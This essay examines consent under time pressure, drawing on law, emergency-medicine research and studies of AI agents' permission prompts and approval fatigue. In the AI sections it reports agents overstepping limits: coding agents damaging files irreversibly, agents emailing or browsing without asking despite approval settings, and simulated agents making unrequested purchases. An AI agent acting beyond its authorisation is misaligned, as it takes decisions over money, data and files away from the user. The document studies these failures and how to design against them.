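Under the doctrine of unconscionability, the terms of the deal also matter. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a US appeals court said that unconscionability generally includes a lack of meaningful choice for one party and terms that unreasonably favour the other. A hurried customer who pays an ordinary price has little basis for a claim under this doctrine, even if she could not have bought from anyone else.

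Maritime salvage, the rescue of ships and cargo in danger, is an especially close parallel because the parties often bargain during the emergency. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), a ship was dragging her anchor towards another in bad weather. The master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's master agreed. An English court set the agreement aside as inequitable and awarded the tug £200. The 1989 International Convention on Salvage allows courts to annul or modify a contract made under the influence of danger if its terms are inequitable.

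The ship's master had wanted the tug's rope, and the objection was to the price. The court still allowed the tug's crew to be paid and did not treat the tug as a trespasser. Wertheimer called deals like this mutually advantageous exploitation. Both sides gain and the consent may be valid, but one side takes unfair advantage of the other. *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People* also holds that desperate people can give valid consent, and that only agents, not circumstances, can wrongfully coerce or exploit.

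*Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* disputes this sharp line between people and circumstances. It argues that social circumstances can have a controlling influence even on a person who has kept their self-control. An addict who sees a trial as the only source of free heroin may feel pressured to enrol even if no researcher has threatened them. If so, checking only for threats will miss some cases where consent is not fully voluntary.

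### "Freely given" consent to the use of data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter about consent to the use of personal data. Such consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. According to the regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment. The detriment need not be a threat the person could not resist.

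Unequal power also counts against consent. According to the recitals, consent should not be the legal basis for using data where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly where one is a public authority. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the regulation, applies similar reasoning to employers and recognises that imbalances occur elsewhere. However, in a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that users can validly consent to data use by a company that dominates its market, though its dominance is an important factor in deciding whether their consent was valid.

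The regulation also requires taking "utmost account" of whether a service is conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance* describes two extreme views of such conditions. Under the first, a company coerces people whenever it makes any benefit depend on their data. Under the second, people choose freely whenever they can refuse without significant harm. The GDPR falls between these, and is much stricter about a condition when the data is unnecessary.

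US regulators have taken a similar view of some medical research. The federal Office for Human Research Protections ruled that, in trials that may benefit participants medically, researchers cannot require them to let their leftover samples be kept for unrelated future studies, because it considered this coercive. Steel and Wendler (2022) disagree in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*. They think researchers may impose conditions that serve the ethical aims of research, including its value to society, but not conditions that don't, such as washing the researchers' cars.

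Their argument does not easily apply to emergency care. Nobody has a right to join a clinical trial, but a patient with chest pain has a strong claim to treatment. A hospital that treated her only if she let a software company train its models on the recording would be using her need for care to obtain something her treatment does not require. The same concern arises when a hospital puts this permission on its general admission form.

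A European emergency line would have difficulty relying on callers' consent, because it is usually a public authority and the caller needs help immediately. The GDPR provides other legal bases, including tasks in the public interest and protecting someone's life, with extra conditions for health data. If the line would record the call whatever the caller said, it should tell people about the recording when it can and not pretend to ask permission. The European Data Protection Board considers it unfair to tell people that data use is based on consent when it has another legal basis.

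### What a designer has to find out

A designer should first ask who created the pressure. A traveller can be just as desperate when a storm strands her as when a sales team hides the free seats, but only in the second case does she have a complaint against the seller. The answer is less clear when the deployer's earlier decisions caused the shortage. If an emergency line cut its human operators to push callers towards an AI, it could not treat the resulting queue as bad luck. The employer in Zimmerman's island example is in a similar position because he blocked the better alternative before making the offer.

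Consent can be valid even when the person asking for it benefits, as surgeons do when they are paid to operate, but that benefit is a reason to check the terms. An AI note-taker saves the doctor typing and may let the doctor give the patient more attention. If the software company also gets a recording to train on, the patient should be able to refuse that part separately.

The most practical test is whether refusing leaves the person worse off than if nobody had asked. A caller who declines to deal with an AI should keep their place in the queue. The harm is easy to miss when the request itself causes it. XY had nothing to explain until the doctor responded to the refusal by asking what was the matter. An AI can avoid this by accepting a no without asking for a reason. But the test assumes the person was being treated properly to begin with. The slave owner's proposal would pass, so the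 designer still has to check what the person was owed.

Finally, the designer should ask whether the request goes beyond what the emergency needs. The traveller's agent needs permission to spend a stated amount on two seats and give up the morning ones, but not to store her card for future purchases. An emergency line needs to know where the crash is, but it can dispatch an ambulance without permission to use the caller's voice in training. Extra requests seem as urgent as the necessary one when they are made together, and a person in a hurry is unlikely to separate them.

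### Taking advantage of need

These tests may seem too lenient towards people who profit from emergencies they did not cause. An airline that triples its fares when a rival cancels flights has threatened nobody, and its stranded customers are better off with an expensive seat than with none. If their consent is valid, they may seem to have no grounds for complaint.

One reply is that the baseline should include the moral claims of people in need. Millum mentions a rescuer who will pull a drowning man from the water only if the man signs over all his property. Because the rescuer has a duty to save him, the proposal is a threat to let him drown. This reply covers easy rescues and emergency treatment, but probably not an airline seat, which nobody has a general duty to supply cheaply.

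In other cases, it is better to say that the consent is valid but the terms may still be unfair. Treating every desperate person's yes as invalid would often deny them the help they want. *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* discusses the worry that better pay would make surrogacy too tempting for poor women to resist. If an offer that is hard to resist made consent invalid, paying the women fairly would, oddly, undermine their consent. The salvage court avoided this problem by letting the rescue stand and reducing the price.

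That remedy requires a court case afterwards, and few travellers will sue over one expensive ticket. A booking agent's deployer therefore needs to limit the terms before anyone is in trouble. The deployer can keep the agent's fee from rising as departure approaches, and require the agent to mention any cheaper seat that would get the traveller there in time.

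## How emergency medicine handles consent

When a patient has no time to consider a request, doctors and medical researchers handle consent in several ways, from getting a signed form to not asking at all. Most of the evidence about these methods comes from clinical trials. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random so that they can compare the results, and they need permission for this as well as for the treatment. An AI note-taker in an emergency department raises a similar problem, because it is also something the patient did not come for.

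### Standard consent

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* (2011) allows researchers to seek consent only in circumstances that give people enough opportunity to consider whether to take part. American trials have usually followed the standard consent procedure, including the long consent form, even with people having a heart attack or a stroke.

In *Emergency Consent*, Dickert, Scicluna and colleagues (2019) describe the P-CARE study, in which they asked 176 people what it had been like to decide, in an emergency, about joining one of 17 trials at six US institutions. Ninety-two were heart attack patients. The other 84 came from stroke trials, and 69 of them were surrogates deciding for patients who couldn't. Only 14% of the stroke respondents rated their stress at the time as five or less out of ten, compared with 42% of the heart attack patients.

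After some prompting, 89% of the stroke respondents and 62% of the heart attack patients remembered the trial, but few could explain it. When interviewers asked what it had been about, 18% of the stroke respondents who answered this part and 6% of the heart attack patients said it compared treatments.

The interviewers asked only the 132 people who remembered the trial about consent. Among the heart attack patients, 38% recalled that the description of the trial took less than five minutes, and 13% recalled that it took more than fifteen. For stroke patients, the figures were 18% and 37%. Most people then decided whether to take part within five minutes (81% for heart attack, 63% for stroke). Fewer than half of the heart attack patients had read any of the consent form.

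Most were still glad that someone had asked them first (92% in the stroke group and 83% in the heart attack group), and fewer than 10% had felt pressured. Dickert and colleagues also report that 16% of the stroke group and 26% of the heart attack group would have preferred not to be asked, but the interview question was about whether they would have preferred the doctor to enrol them and ask later if they wanted to stay in. At least 11 people must have said both that they were glad someone had asked and that they would have preferred the doctor to decide, so these preferences may not be very firm.

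The study has other limits. Only 36% of the people referred to it agreed to an interview, which took place on average 1.9 years after the stroke or 2.8 years after the heart attack. Everyone had enrolled in a trial, so nobody who refused could describe the experience. Those who had forgotten the trial, and might have had the most reason to call the request pointless, never got the questions about consent. The results are better evidence that people rarely resent a request than that the request informed them. They also count against the form, which 35% of the heart attack patients wished they had not had to sign. (The team has since drafted shorter ones with patients' help.)

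### Brief consent

Brief consent is a short spoken request that covers only the essentials, with fuller information given later. TASTE, a trial of using suction to remove clots from blocked heart arteries, used a simple spoken script. Dickert and Miller (2015), in *Involving patients in enrolment decisions for acute myocardial infarction trials*, cite this approach as one of several workable methods. In the IMMEDIATE trial, paramedics excluded patients who were clearly incapacitated and read the others a short statement that gave them a chance to decline.

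Dickert and Miller also wrote their own script for a trial of two blood thinners. It takes less than a minute to read and explains that both medicines are approved, that doctors do not know which is better, and that patients like this one are joining a study of them. Patients are enrolled unless they object. This is a weaker procedure than asking for a yes, because it also enrolls patients who are too breathless or confused to object.

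*Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction* (Olsson, Ring and colleagues, 2020) provides the most useful evidence on brief consent. In VALIDATE-SWEDEHEART, a Swedish trial of about 6,000 people, patients with the most urgent kind of heart attack agreed aloud in front of a witness, then received written information after treatment and signed within a day. Patients with a less urgent kind signed before treatment.

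A week later, nurses telephoned 414 of the participants. Almost all (94%) remembered the request, 85% of those felt positive about it, and 88% had not wanted more information. Most (68%) wanted doctors to ask before including them, 5% would have preferred to hear afterwards, and 27% did not mind either way. Among the most urgent patients, 79% felt positive, compared with 91% of the others. These figures probably overstate approval of the procedure, because the nurses worked for the trial and could not question the 6.1% of patients who had declined to join it.

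### Surrogate decisions

A brief request does not help patients who cannot speak or follow a sentence. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013) reports that over a third of stroke patients need someone else, a surrogate, to consent for them. The surrogate is meant to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Informed consent procedures for emergency interventional research* (Kompanje, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) examined 146 trials in brain injury and stroke. About nine in ten of the trials that described their consent procedure allowed surrogates to consent.

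Surrogates misjudge what the patient would want around 32% of the time, according to earlier research cited in *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, 2026). In one study cited by Kompanje and colleagues, 67% of surrogates who refused consent gave their own anxiety as a reason, and a doctor can learn little from that about the patient's wishes. Among those who consented, 87% mentioned trust in the medical team and 10% mentioned not wanting to disappoint it.

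Finding and informing a surrogate takes time too. The protocol of *MR CLEAN-NO IV*, a Dutch stroke trial, reports that getting proper consent took more than an hour in an earlier trial, even with a representative present. Each hour of delay in reopening the blocked artery raises the risk of disability by six or seven percentage points.

### Deferred consent and the HEAT-PPCI dispute

Under deferred consent, doctors enrol the patient first and ask afterwards whether the study may continue and use the data. A Liverpool hospital did this in HEAT-PPCI, a trial that compared two blood thinners, heparin and bivalirudin, in 1,829 heart attack patients. Nobody mentioned the trial to them before treatment. According to Relias Media's *Informed consent and STEMI research participants controversy*, the doctors had assigned half the patients to a drug within five minutes of arrival. Only four refused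 when researchers asked them later. About 1% died before anyone could ask, and the researchers kept their data with the agreement of an official advisory group, according to the NHS's *Unfractionated heparin versus bivalirudin in primary percutaneous coronary intervention*.

The cardiologist William O'Neill publicly told the investigators that he was "extremely bothered" by the delayed consent, according to The Hospitalist's *Delayed consent in HEAT-PPCI draws criticism*. The investigators answered that both drugs were in routine use, that three UK oversight bodies and a panel of patients had approved the design, and that a person in pain, perhaps drugged, and minutes from an operation could not give informed consent. In Cardiovascular News' *Use of delayed consent in HEAT-PPCI was "entirely ethical"*, the bioethicist David Shaw argues that asking first could have harmed patients by delaying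 treatment, that doctors normally choose between these drugs without consulting anyone, and that patients who objected would have withdrawn.

That last argument is weak because the patient had already received the drug by the time researchers asked, and refusing could only withhold data from the trial. Gregg Stone, a cardiologist who had worked on an earlier trial that favoured bivalirudin, thought the near-unanimous agreement showed that patients felt helpless. He also told Relias Media that about 60% of his own heart attack patients decline trials when he asks beforehand. Dickert and Miller put the usual refusal rate at 10 to 15%.

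The Swedish trial gives a closer comparison because it tested the same two drugs. At the Swedish refusal rate of 6.1%, about 110 of the Liverpool patients enrolled in HEAT-PPCI would have declined. This estimate is rough because half of the Swedish patients had less urgent heart attacks, and the urgent ones were asked later in their care, after doctors had taken images of the artery.

The term "deferred consent" is also misleading. Kompanje and colleagues point out that people can consent only to what has not happened yet, so a patient who agrees the next day authorises only the follow-up and the use of the data. Enrolling the patient in the first place needs some other justification.

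### What patients think of being asked afterwards

Patients mostly tolerate deferred consent, though fewer would choose it. *Deferred Consent in an Acute Stroke Trial* (Koopman, Verbaan and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 89 patients or relatives from ULTRA, a Dutch trial of a drug for bleeding around the brain. While 92% agreed with the use of deferred consent in the trial, only 35% preferred it. Another 36% had no preference, and 17% would have preferred an immediate request. None said that it had lowered their trust in doctors. The letter sent with the survey may have raised agreement, because it explained why the trial had deferred consent and said that an ethics committee had approved this.

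More recent surveys had similar results. Wolsink, Schreuder and Boogaarts found that 88% of 100 respondents accepted deferral in a trial of brain surgery, which is much more invasive than a drug. Fewer than half felt well enough informed about the deferral itself. Eussen and colleagues questioned survivors and relatives from a cardiac arrest trial, and 81% of 32 respondents were in favour of deferral. Seven of them had not known about the trial. The researchers heard from only 8 of the 57 families whose relative had died before anyone could ask for consent.

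*Exploring the inclusion of under-served groups in trials methodology research*, however, cites a stroke study in which 91% of respondents opposed deferred consent, and warns that researchers have seldom sought the views of ethnic minorities. The treatments being tested may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In *Patient and proxies' attitudes towards deferred consent in randomised trials*, van den Bos, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) discuss ESCAPE, a trial whose participants generally disapproved of deferral. It compared standard care with standard care plus removal of the clot. Removing the clot turned out to help a great deal, so patients who received only standard care may have felt that chance had denied them an effective treatment. In their own interviews about other stroke trials, 20 of 23 people found deferral acceptable.

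### The emergency treatment exception

The law in many countries has a simpler rule for treatment than for research, called the emergency treatment exception. A doctor may treat a patient who cannot consent if waiting would threaten the patient's life or health, nobody with authority to decide is available in time, and the doctor knows of no refusal. The exception is justified because the patient needs help and would presumably want it. Lawyers sometimes call this implied consent, although an unconscious patient has not agreed to anything.

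Two Canadian cases show the limits of the emergency exception. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a surgeon performing a Caesarean section found tumours in the woman's uterus and tied her fallopian tubes to spare her the risks of another pregnancy. The court held him liable because the sterilisation, though convenient to do then, could have waited until she woke up. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor gave blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing transfusions. The court held him liable for battery, even though he may have saved her life.

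The emergency exception to consent does not cover a frightened patient who can still decide. Clinicians may find this distinction hard to apply. In *Challenges in Obtaining Informed Consent for Endovascular Thrombectomy in Acute Stroke*, a survey about removing clots from the brain, 83% of respondents had never had training at their institution on obtaining consent for the procedure. One respondent thought asking for consent seemed excessive, like seeking it for CPR.

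### The US exception for research

Faris, Dewar and colleagues report in *Protocol for Deferral of Consent in Acute Stroke Trials* that deferred consent is spreading in Canada and Europe, but that US rules do not permit it. The United States has instead had an exception from informed consent since 1996, set out in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. An ethics committee may approve a trial under this exception only if patients' lives are at risk, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, taking part could benefit the patients themselves, and the trial would be impractical without the exception.

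The committee must find that consent is not feasible because the patients' condition prevents them from consenting, the treatment has to start before researchers could get a representative's consent, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. All three reasons must hold, so a shortage of time alone is not enough. The third also stops researchers from using the exception where they could have asked people while they were well.

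Before the trial, researchers must also consult the communities from which patients will come and publish their plans and the risks. An independent committee monitors the data during the trial. While treatment could still work, researchers must try to reach a legal representative and, if they can't, a relative, who may object to the patient's enrolment. As soon as feasible, they must tell the patient or family about the enrolment and explain that they can withdraw without penalty. Researchers publish the results after the trial.

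*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* describes nine public meetings that researchers held, with 156 attendees in total, about a trial of sedatives given before doctors insert a breathing tube. The attendees broadly supported the trial but wanted researchers to tell patients promptly that they had been enrolled.

Unlike deferred consent, the exception keeps a patient in the trial by default if nobody ever becomes available to decide. Kompanje and colleagues cite a review of 28 trials that used the exception or a related waiver, in which 0.6% of 63,947 enrolments ended in withdrawal or lacked consent to continue. Disapproval was more common in interviews about RAMPART, a trial of ways for paramedics to stop a prolonged seizure, during which a patient cannot discuss research. Interviewers spoke to 24 patients and 37 surrogates after the enrolments.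 Of those who answered, 82% were glad of the enrolment, but only 73% found enrolment without consent acceptable, and 17% found it unacceptable. Some people were evidently glad to have been part of the trial but objected to enrolment without consent.

Sahan, Cowan and Sheehan (2025) argue in *The role of the enrolling clinician in emergency research* that even after an ethics committee approves the consent exception for a whole study, the clinician should judge whether to use it for each patient. The committee cannot know, for example, that one patient is lucid enough to shake his head.

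### Is a partial request an empty ritual?

Rod Stables, who led HEAT-PPCI, thought it might be unethical to burden heart attack patients with a question they could not answer in an informed way. On this view, asking eases the doctor's conscience without helping the patient. The poor recall in P-CARE gives his view some support.

Waiting until after treatment to ask for consent does not solve the problem of poor understanding. In interviews by van den Bos and colleagues, only five of 23 people knew that chance had decided their treatment, even though researchers had sought consent after treatment, typically a day after enrolment. If poor understanding makes a request meaningless, many deferred requests are meaningless too.

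Dickert and Miller argue that asking a hurried patient for consent does some good even if the patient can't give valid informed consent. It lets people who don't want to be in a study refuse, it means staff are open about what is happening, and it may make patients feel that staff respect them. The first reason is the most persuasive. A refusal counts even when the patient is poorly informed, as it does with surgery, and the Swedish refusals suggest that some patients use the chance to say no.

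How much time asking for consent adds is harder to settle. Kompanje and colleagues report a median of 25 minutes from arrival to random assignment in recent Dutch trials with deferred consent, compared with 76 in the earlier trial that asked first, but hospitals had also become faster in between. In ESCAPE, the difference between patients with deferred consent and the rest was about six minutes and could have been due to chance. Both comparisons involved fuller consent procedures than a script lasting under a minute. The Swedish researchers in Stables's comparison asked for consent and still recruited thousands of people.

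Doctors should normally ask for consent when a patient is awake and can follow a sentence. It is fair to call consent a ritual when someone on a trolley signs a long form without reading it, or when doctors treat that agreement as fully informed.

### What carries over to AI

The traveller with fifty minutes until departure is more like the lucid heart attack patient than the patient having a seizure, because she can understand a short request and refuse it. Her agent should therefore borrow from brief consent by giving her the essentials now and the full fare rules in writing afterwards. A deadline alone would not bring her under either exception. The treatment exception better fits an emergency line whose caller has stopped answering, since the line can assume the caller wants an ambulance and send one. The limit in *Murray* still applies, because keeping the recording to train a model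 can wait until the caller can answer.

The treatment exception is a poor fit for an AI note-taker, because somebody can usually write the notes a doctor needs on an unconscious patient without recording. A hospital that records first and asks later can at least delete the file if the patient refuses, whereas the Liverpool doctors could not take back a drug they had given.

Emergency medicine also relies less on a hurried yes than a commercial agent would, because patients have other protections. An ethics committee has judged the risks before a doctor reads out a trial script, and the doctor has a professional duty to the patient and can lose their licence for breaching it. In HEAT-PPCI, patients received a drug they might well have had anyway. The agent's deployer may have no such duty to the user and may earn a commission on the more expensive seat. A deployer that copies only the short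 script leaves out much of what makes it acceptable in medicine.

The survey results also do not transfer easily to AI systems. Respondents were judging doctors who had just treated them or a relative, and many said yes out of trust. A hospital that adds an AI note-taker may benefit from that trust without having earned it for the software, and an airline cannot assume its customers trust it at all. Software also cannot always make the judgement that Sahan and colleagues ask of clinicians. An AI on a phone line, for example, cannot see the caller shake his head.

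Public consultation would be easier to copy. Before an AI starts answering a city's emergency line, the city could hold meetings to ask residents what the AI may do when a caller cannot reply. An airline would find it harder to gather its passengers, but it can ask each of them at booking, when they aren't rushing to catch a flight.

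## Deciding whether to ask, act or wait

Some decisions only arise on the day of travel, however much an airline settles with its passengers at booking. Once the airline has cancelled the connection, the traveller's agent can buy the two seats, ask her first, or do nothing and leave her with the free seats in the morning. The best choice depends on how likely she is to want the seats, how much harm a mistake would do, and how far the agent can rely on her answer.

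### Weighing a question against an action

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that could ask, act or do nothing. It read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Horvitz compared the options by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Asking is usually worse than acting if the user wants the action, because it takes time, but usually better if the user doesn't, because a needless question does less damage than an unwanted action. These comparisons set two probability thresholds, and the program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the higher one.

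Horvitz gave asking one value if the user wanted the action and another if not. People under stress may also give the wrong answer, so it helps to split those values further. Let p be the chance that the person wants the action, b its benefit if they do, and h its harm if they don't. Let q be the chance that someone who wants it says yes, r the chance that someone who doesn't want it says no, and d the cost of the delay. If doing nothing counts as zero:

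- Acting without asking is worth pb − (1 − p)h.
- Asking first is worth pqb − (1 − p)(1 − r)h − d.

Asking is therefore better than acting when (1 − p)rh is greater than p(1 − q)b + d. The left side is the harm that a truthful no prevents. The right side is the benefit lost when someone refuses by mistake, plus the harm caused by the delay.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent is 80% sure the traveller wants to fly tonight (p = 0.8) and that arriving tonight is worth $300 to her after the fare. Buying non-refundable tickets she doesn't want would cost her $900. If the agent asks, she will say yes 95% of the time if she wants the seats and refuse 60% of the time if she doesn't (r = 0.6). Asking costs $30, mainly because someone else may take the seats meanwhile. Buying without asking is then worth $240 − $180 = $60, and asking is worth $228 − $72 − $30 = $126. With everything else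 fixed, asking is the best option when p is between about 0.60 and 0.92.

Now suppose that stress makes her say yes by reflex, so that she would refuse unwanted tickets only 20% of the time. Asking is now worth $54, slightly less than buying without asking, because the question takes time and still lets through four out of five unwanted purchases. But this is a poor reason to skip the question. Raising r back to 0.6 would be worth $72, so the agent could reasonably spend some time getting a better answer, perhaps by waiting until she has stopped walking. LookOut also timed its offers of help, giving people more time to read longer messages first.

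Horvitz noted that failing to act can do more harm when a user is rushed, which lowers the threshold for acting without asking. That is reasonable for a program whose typical mistake is opening an unwanted calendar window. For the traveller, haste may raise b, but it does not make an unwanted ticket cheaper. Even if b doubled to $600, with r at 0.6, asking would still have a higher expected value than acting, at $354 compared with $300.

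### Doing the reversible part first

The agent may not have to choose yet. Suppose the airline will hold two seats for half an hour at no charge, and the annoyance of an unwanted hold is valued at $10. If there is a 12% chance that the traveller doesn't want the hold, the expected harm is $1.20. Asking first would cause a delay valued at $30, so the agent should place the hold and tell her: "I'm holding two seats on tonight's flight until 2:40. You haven't paid anything."

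The hold also keeps anyone else from taking the seats while she thinks about the next question, so the delay might now cost $5 instead of $30.

| Decision | Act without asking | Ask first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Place a free hold | $238 | $197 |
| Buy tickets, no hold, considered answer (r = 0.6) | $60 | $126 |
| Buy tickets, no hold, reflex yes (r = 0.2) | $60 | $54 |
| Buy tickets, seats on hold, considered answer | $60 | $151 |
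| Buy tickets, seats on hold, reflex yes | $60 | $79 |

In the first row, a hold has the same value as the flight. This is too high, but a lower value would not make asking better. The last two rows leave out the hold's expected cost of about $2.

An action is reversible only if someone can undo it fully, cheaply and in time. Some holds fail this test. A hold with a new airline may give the airline the traveller's passport number, which it could keep after the hold lapses. Another hold might release the free seats she already has for the morning, or turn into a purchase when it expires. The agent has to check a hold's terms before treating it as harmless.

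Undoing something in time also requires noticing it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files. The harm was permanent in 40% of the reports that made clear whether recovery was possible. In those that made clear what the user knew, about one user in six noticed the harm late or not at all. People write such reports to complain or to demonstrate a flaw, so the reports don't show how often agents do damage.

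Zhong and colleagues built a file system that stages an agent's changes and keeps the original files intact until the user accepts the result. It asks in advance about sensitive access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents found and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Similarly, a seat hold prepares a booking without completing the purchase.

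Irreversibility may seldom be a reason for an agent to ask before acting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where restoring an earlier version is often easy. The share of irreversible actions is probably higher among agents that spend money or send messages.

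### Consent is more than information

The calculation treats the traveller's yes as evidence of what she wants. But consent also gives permission, which a correct guess cannot replace.

The difference matters most when the agent is confident. If p rises to 0.95 and the other original figures stay the same, buying the tickets without asking is worth $240 and asking is worth $223, so an agent that maximises expected value would buy them without asking. Anyone who thinks people have a right to decide how to spend their own money should reject that result, because the traveller has not yet decided.

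When she told the agent to get her home, she authorised the ordinary steps of that task, since otherwise it would need permission for every search. It is much less clear that she authorised it to spend hundreds of dollars and give up two free seats. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, similarly separates what a task requires from what a user wants the agent to do unprompted. Someone may ask an agent to book a ride to the airport and still want it to check before paying.

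The objection doesn't make the model useless, but it limits the options the model may compare. If an action needs consent that the person hasn't given, acting without asking is not an option, however high p is. The agent can still use the calculation to decide what to hold, when to ask, and whether to wait. If the traveller says no, that settles the matter even if the agent is 99% sure she will regret it. (Saving a life is an exception with conditions of its own.)

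The model also must not add up different people's interests. The traveller's $300 benefit cannot make up for her father's loss of a seat he wanted to keep, so the agent needs his agreement too. The deployer's commission does not belong in b. A reflexive yes is also a problem on this view, because someone who hasn't taken in a request has hardly authorised anything.

### How agents ask now

Current agents often fail to ask selectively. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended either to interrupt constantly or to give users little control. In its ordinary chat mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT asked about every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve one in advance. In agent mode, ChatGPT operated a remote web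 browser for which they could set no permissions, and it opened Gmail without asking.

A setting's name could also mislead users. Claude created an email draft without asking even when the chatbot's "Needs approval" setting was switched on. A user who thinks an agent will always ask has no reason to watch what it does. These tests took place in May and June 2026, and the products may have changed since.

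Even when agents do ask, people often answer in a hurry. *Let the Agent Do It?*, the October 2026 study of software practitioners, surveyed 107 people about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they often approved requests because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". Another described reading nothing when a delivery was three hours away, and testing the result afterwards. These are volunteers' own accounts, and people may be reluctant to admit carelessness.

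Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. Some reports had both problems. One user saw a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script, with no sign of what the script contained. An airline prompt that reads "Confirm itinerary change?" has the same fault if confirming also gives up tomorrow's seats.

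### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026. These high approval rates don't by themselves prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably safe.

The August announcement describes a more revealing experiment, in which researchers replaced one permission prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful. Still, these rates are below the 20% assumed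 for the stressed traveller. If r were 0.05, asking her about the tickets without a hold would be worth only $27.

People with less practice at approving things can do better. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, including a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who made a separate decision on each action blocked about 60% of these. This doesn't directly estimate r, since some people may have wanted the lounge pass, and the requests were less dangerous than those in the coding experiment. But the difference between the two results makes it risky to assume one refusal rate for every setting.

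*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in real projects, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general loosening of standards doesn't explain the change. Better AI code might explain some of the approvals, but growing workloads and habit seem likely to have contributed.

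Each question can therefore make the next answer less reliable, an effect the model leaves out. An agent that asks the traveller about a seat preference, then a hold, then a loyalty number may get a reflexive yes to the $900 purchase. Where it has permission, it should settle the smaller matters itself so that she can give the purchase her attention.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a model that times user checks during a long task to minimise the expected time spent finding and correcting mistakes and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. But saving time is the wrong aim when a step is irreversible. An AI travel agent should check with the user before paying, even if a later check would be quicker on average.

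A deployer can look for signs that approval has become automatic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether review times fail to rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. A single traveller may have no history to compare, but it is a clear warning if they say yes before the agent has stated the price.

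Another response is to have software screen the actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester experiment. A classifier can stop bad actions more reliably than a tired person, but it cannot give permission on the traveller's behalf. The usefulness of its warnings also depends on how she responds. In another arm of Yan's study, an AI reviewer referred all seven excessive actions to the users, who approved them 46% of the time.

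### Advance permission

If people answer badly in a hurry, the obvious remedy is to ask them beforehand. While calm, they can give advance permission for specific actions that the system may take later, when a decision is urgent. This also answers the objection about rights, because the traveller has authorised the purchase.

Yan tested a broad version with 35 of the participants. Before the simulated day began, each of them set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act.

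Standing rules gave less protection than deciding case by case. People with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, while those who decided on every action blocked 60% and those with the AI reviewer blocked 54%. The difference between standing rules and the AI reviewer was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under standing rules, users had approved 133 at the time. People with standing rules accepted $12 travel insurance in 61% of the prompts they saw, compared with 35% among people who decided on every action.

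It is unclear why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that a request had already passed a check, but the study compared whole designs, so it could not isolate a cause. Some participants also joined the rules group after random assignment had ended. Choosing "ask" was reasonable because "spend money" covered both a ride the user had requested and a lounge pass nobody had mentioned, and few people could sensibly answer "allow" or "never" to so broad a category.

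A permission for one journey can be much narrower. When booking, the traveller might tell the agent, "If a cancellation would leave us stuck overnight, buy two seats home that day for up to $450 each, even if they're non-refundable and we lose our free seats. This ends when we land." She has then specified what triggers the purchase, how much the agent may spend, what she gives up, and when the permission expires. Her father should agree to his part separately.

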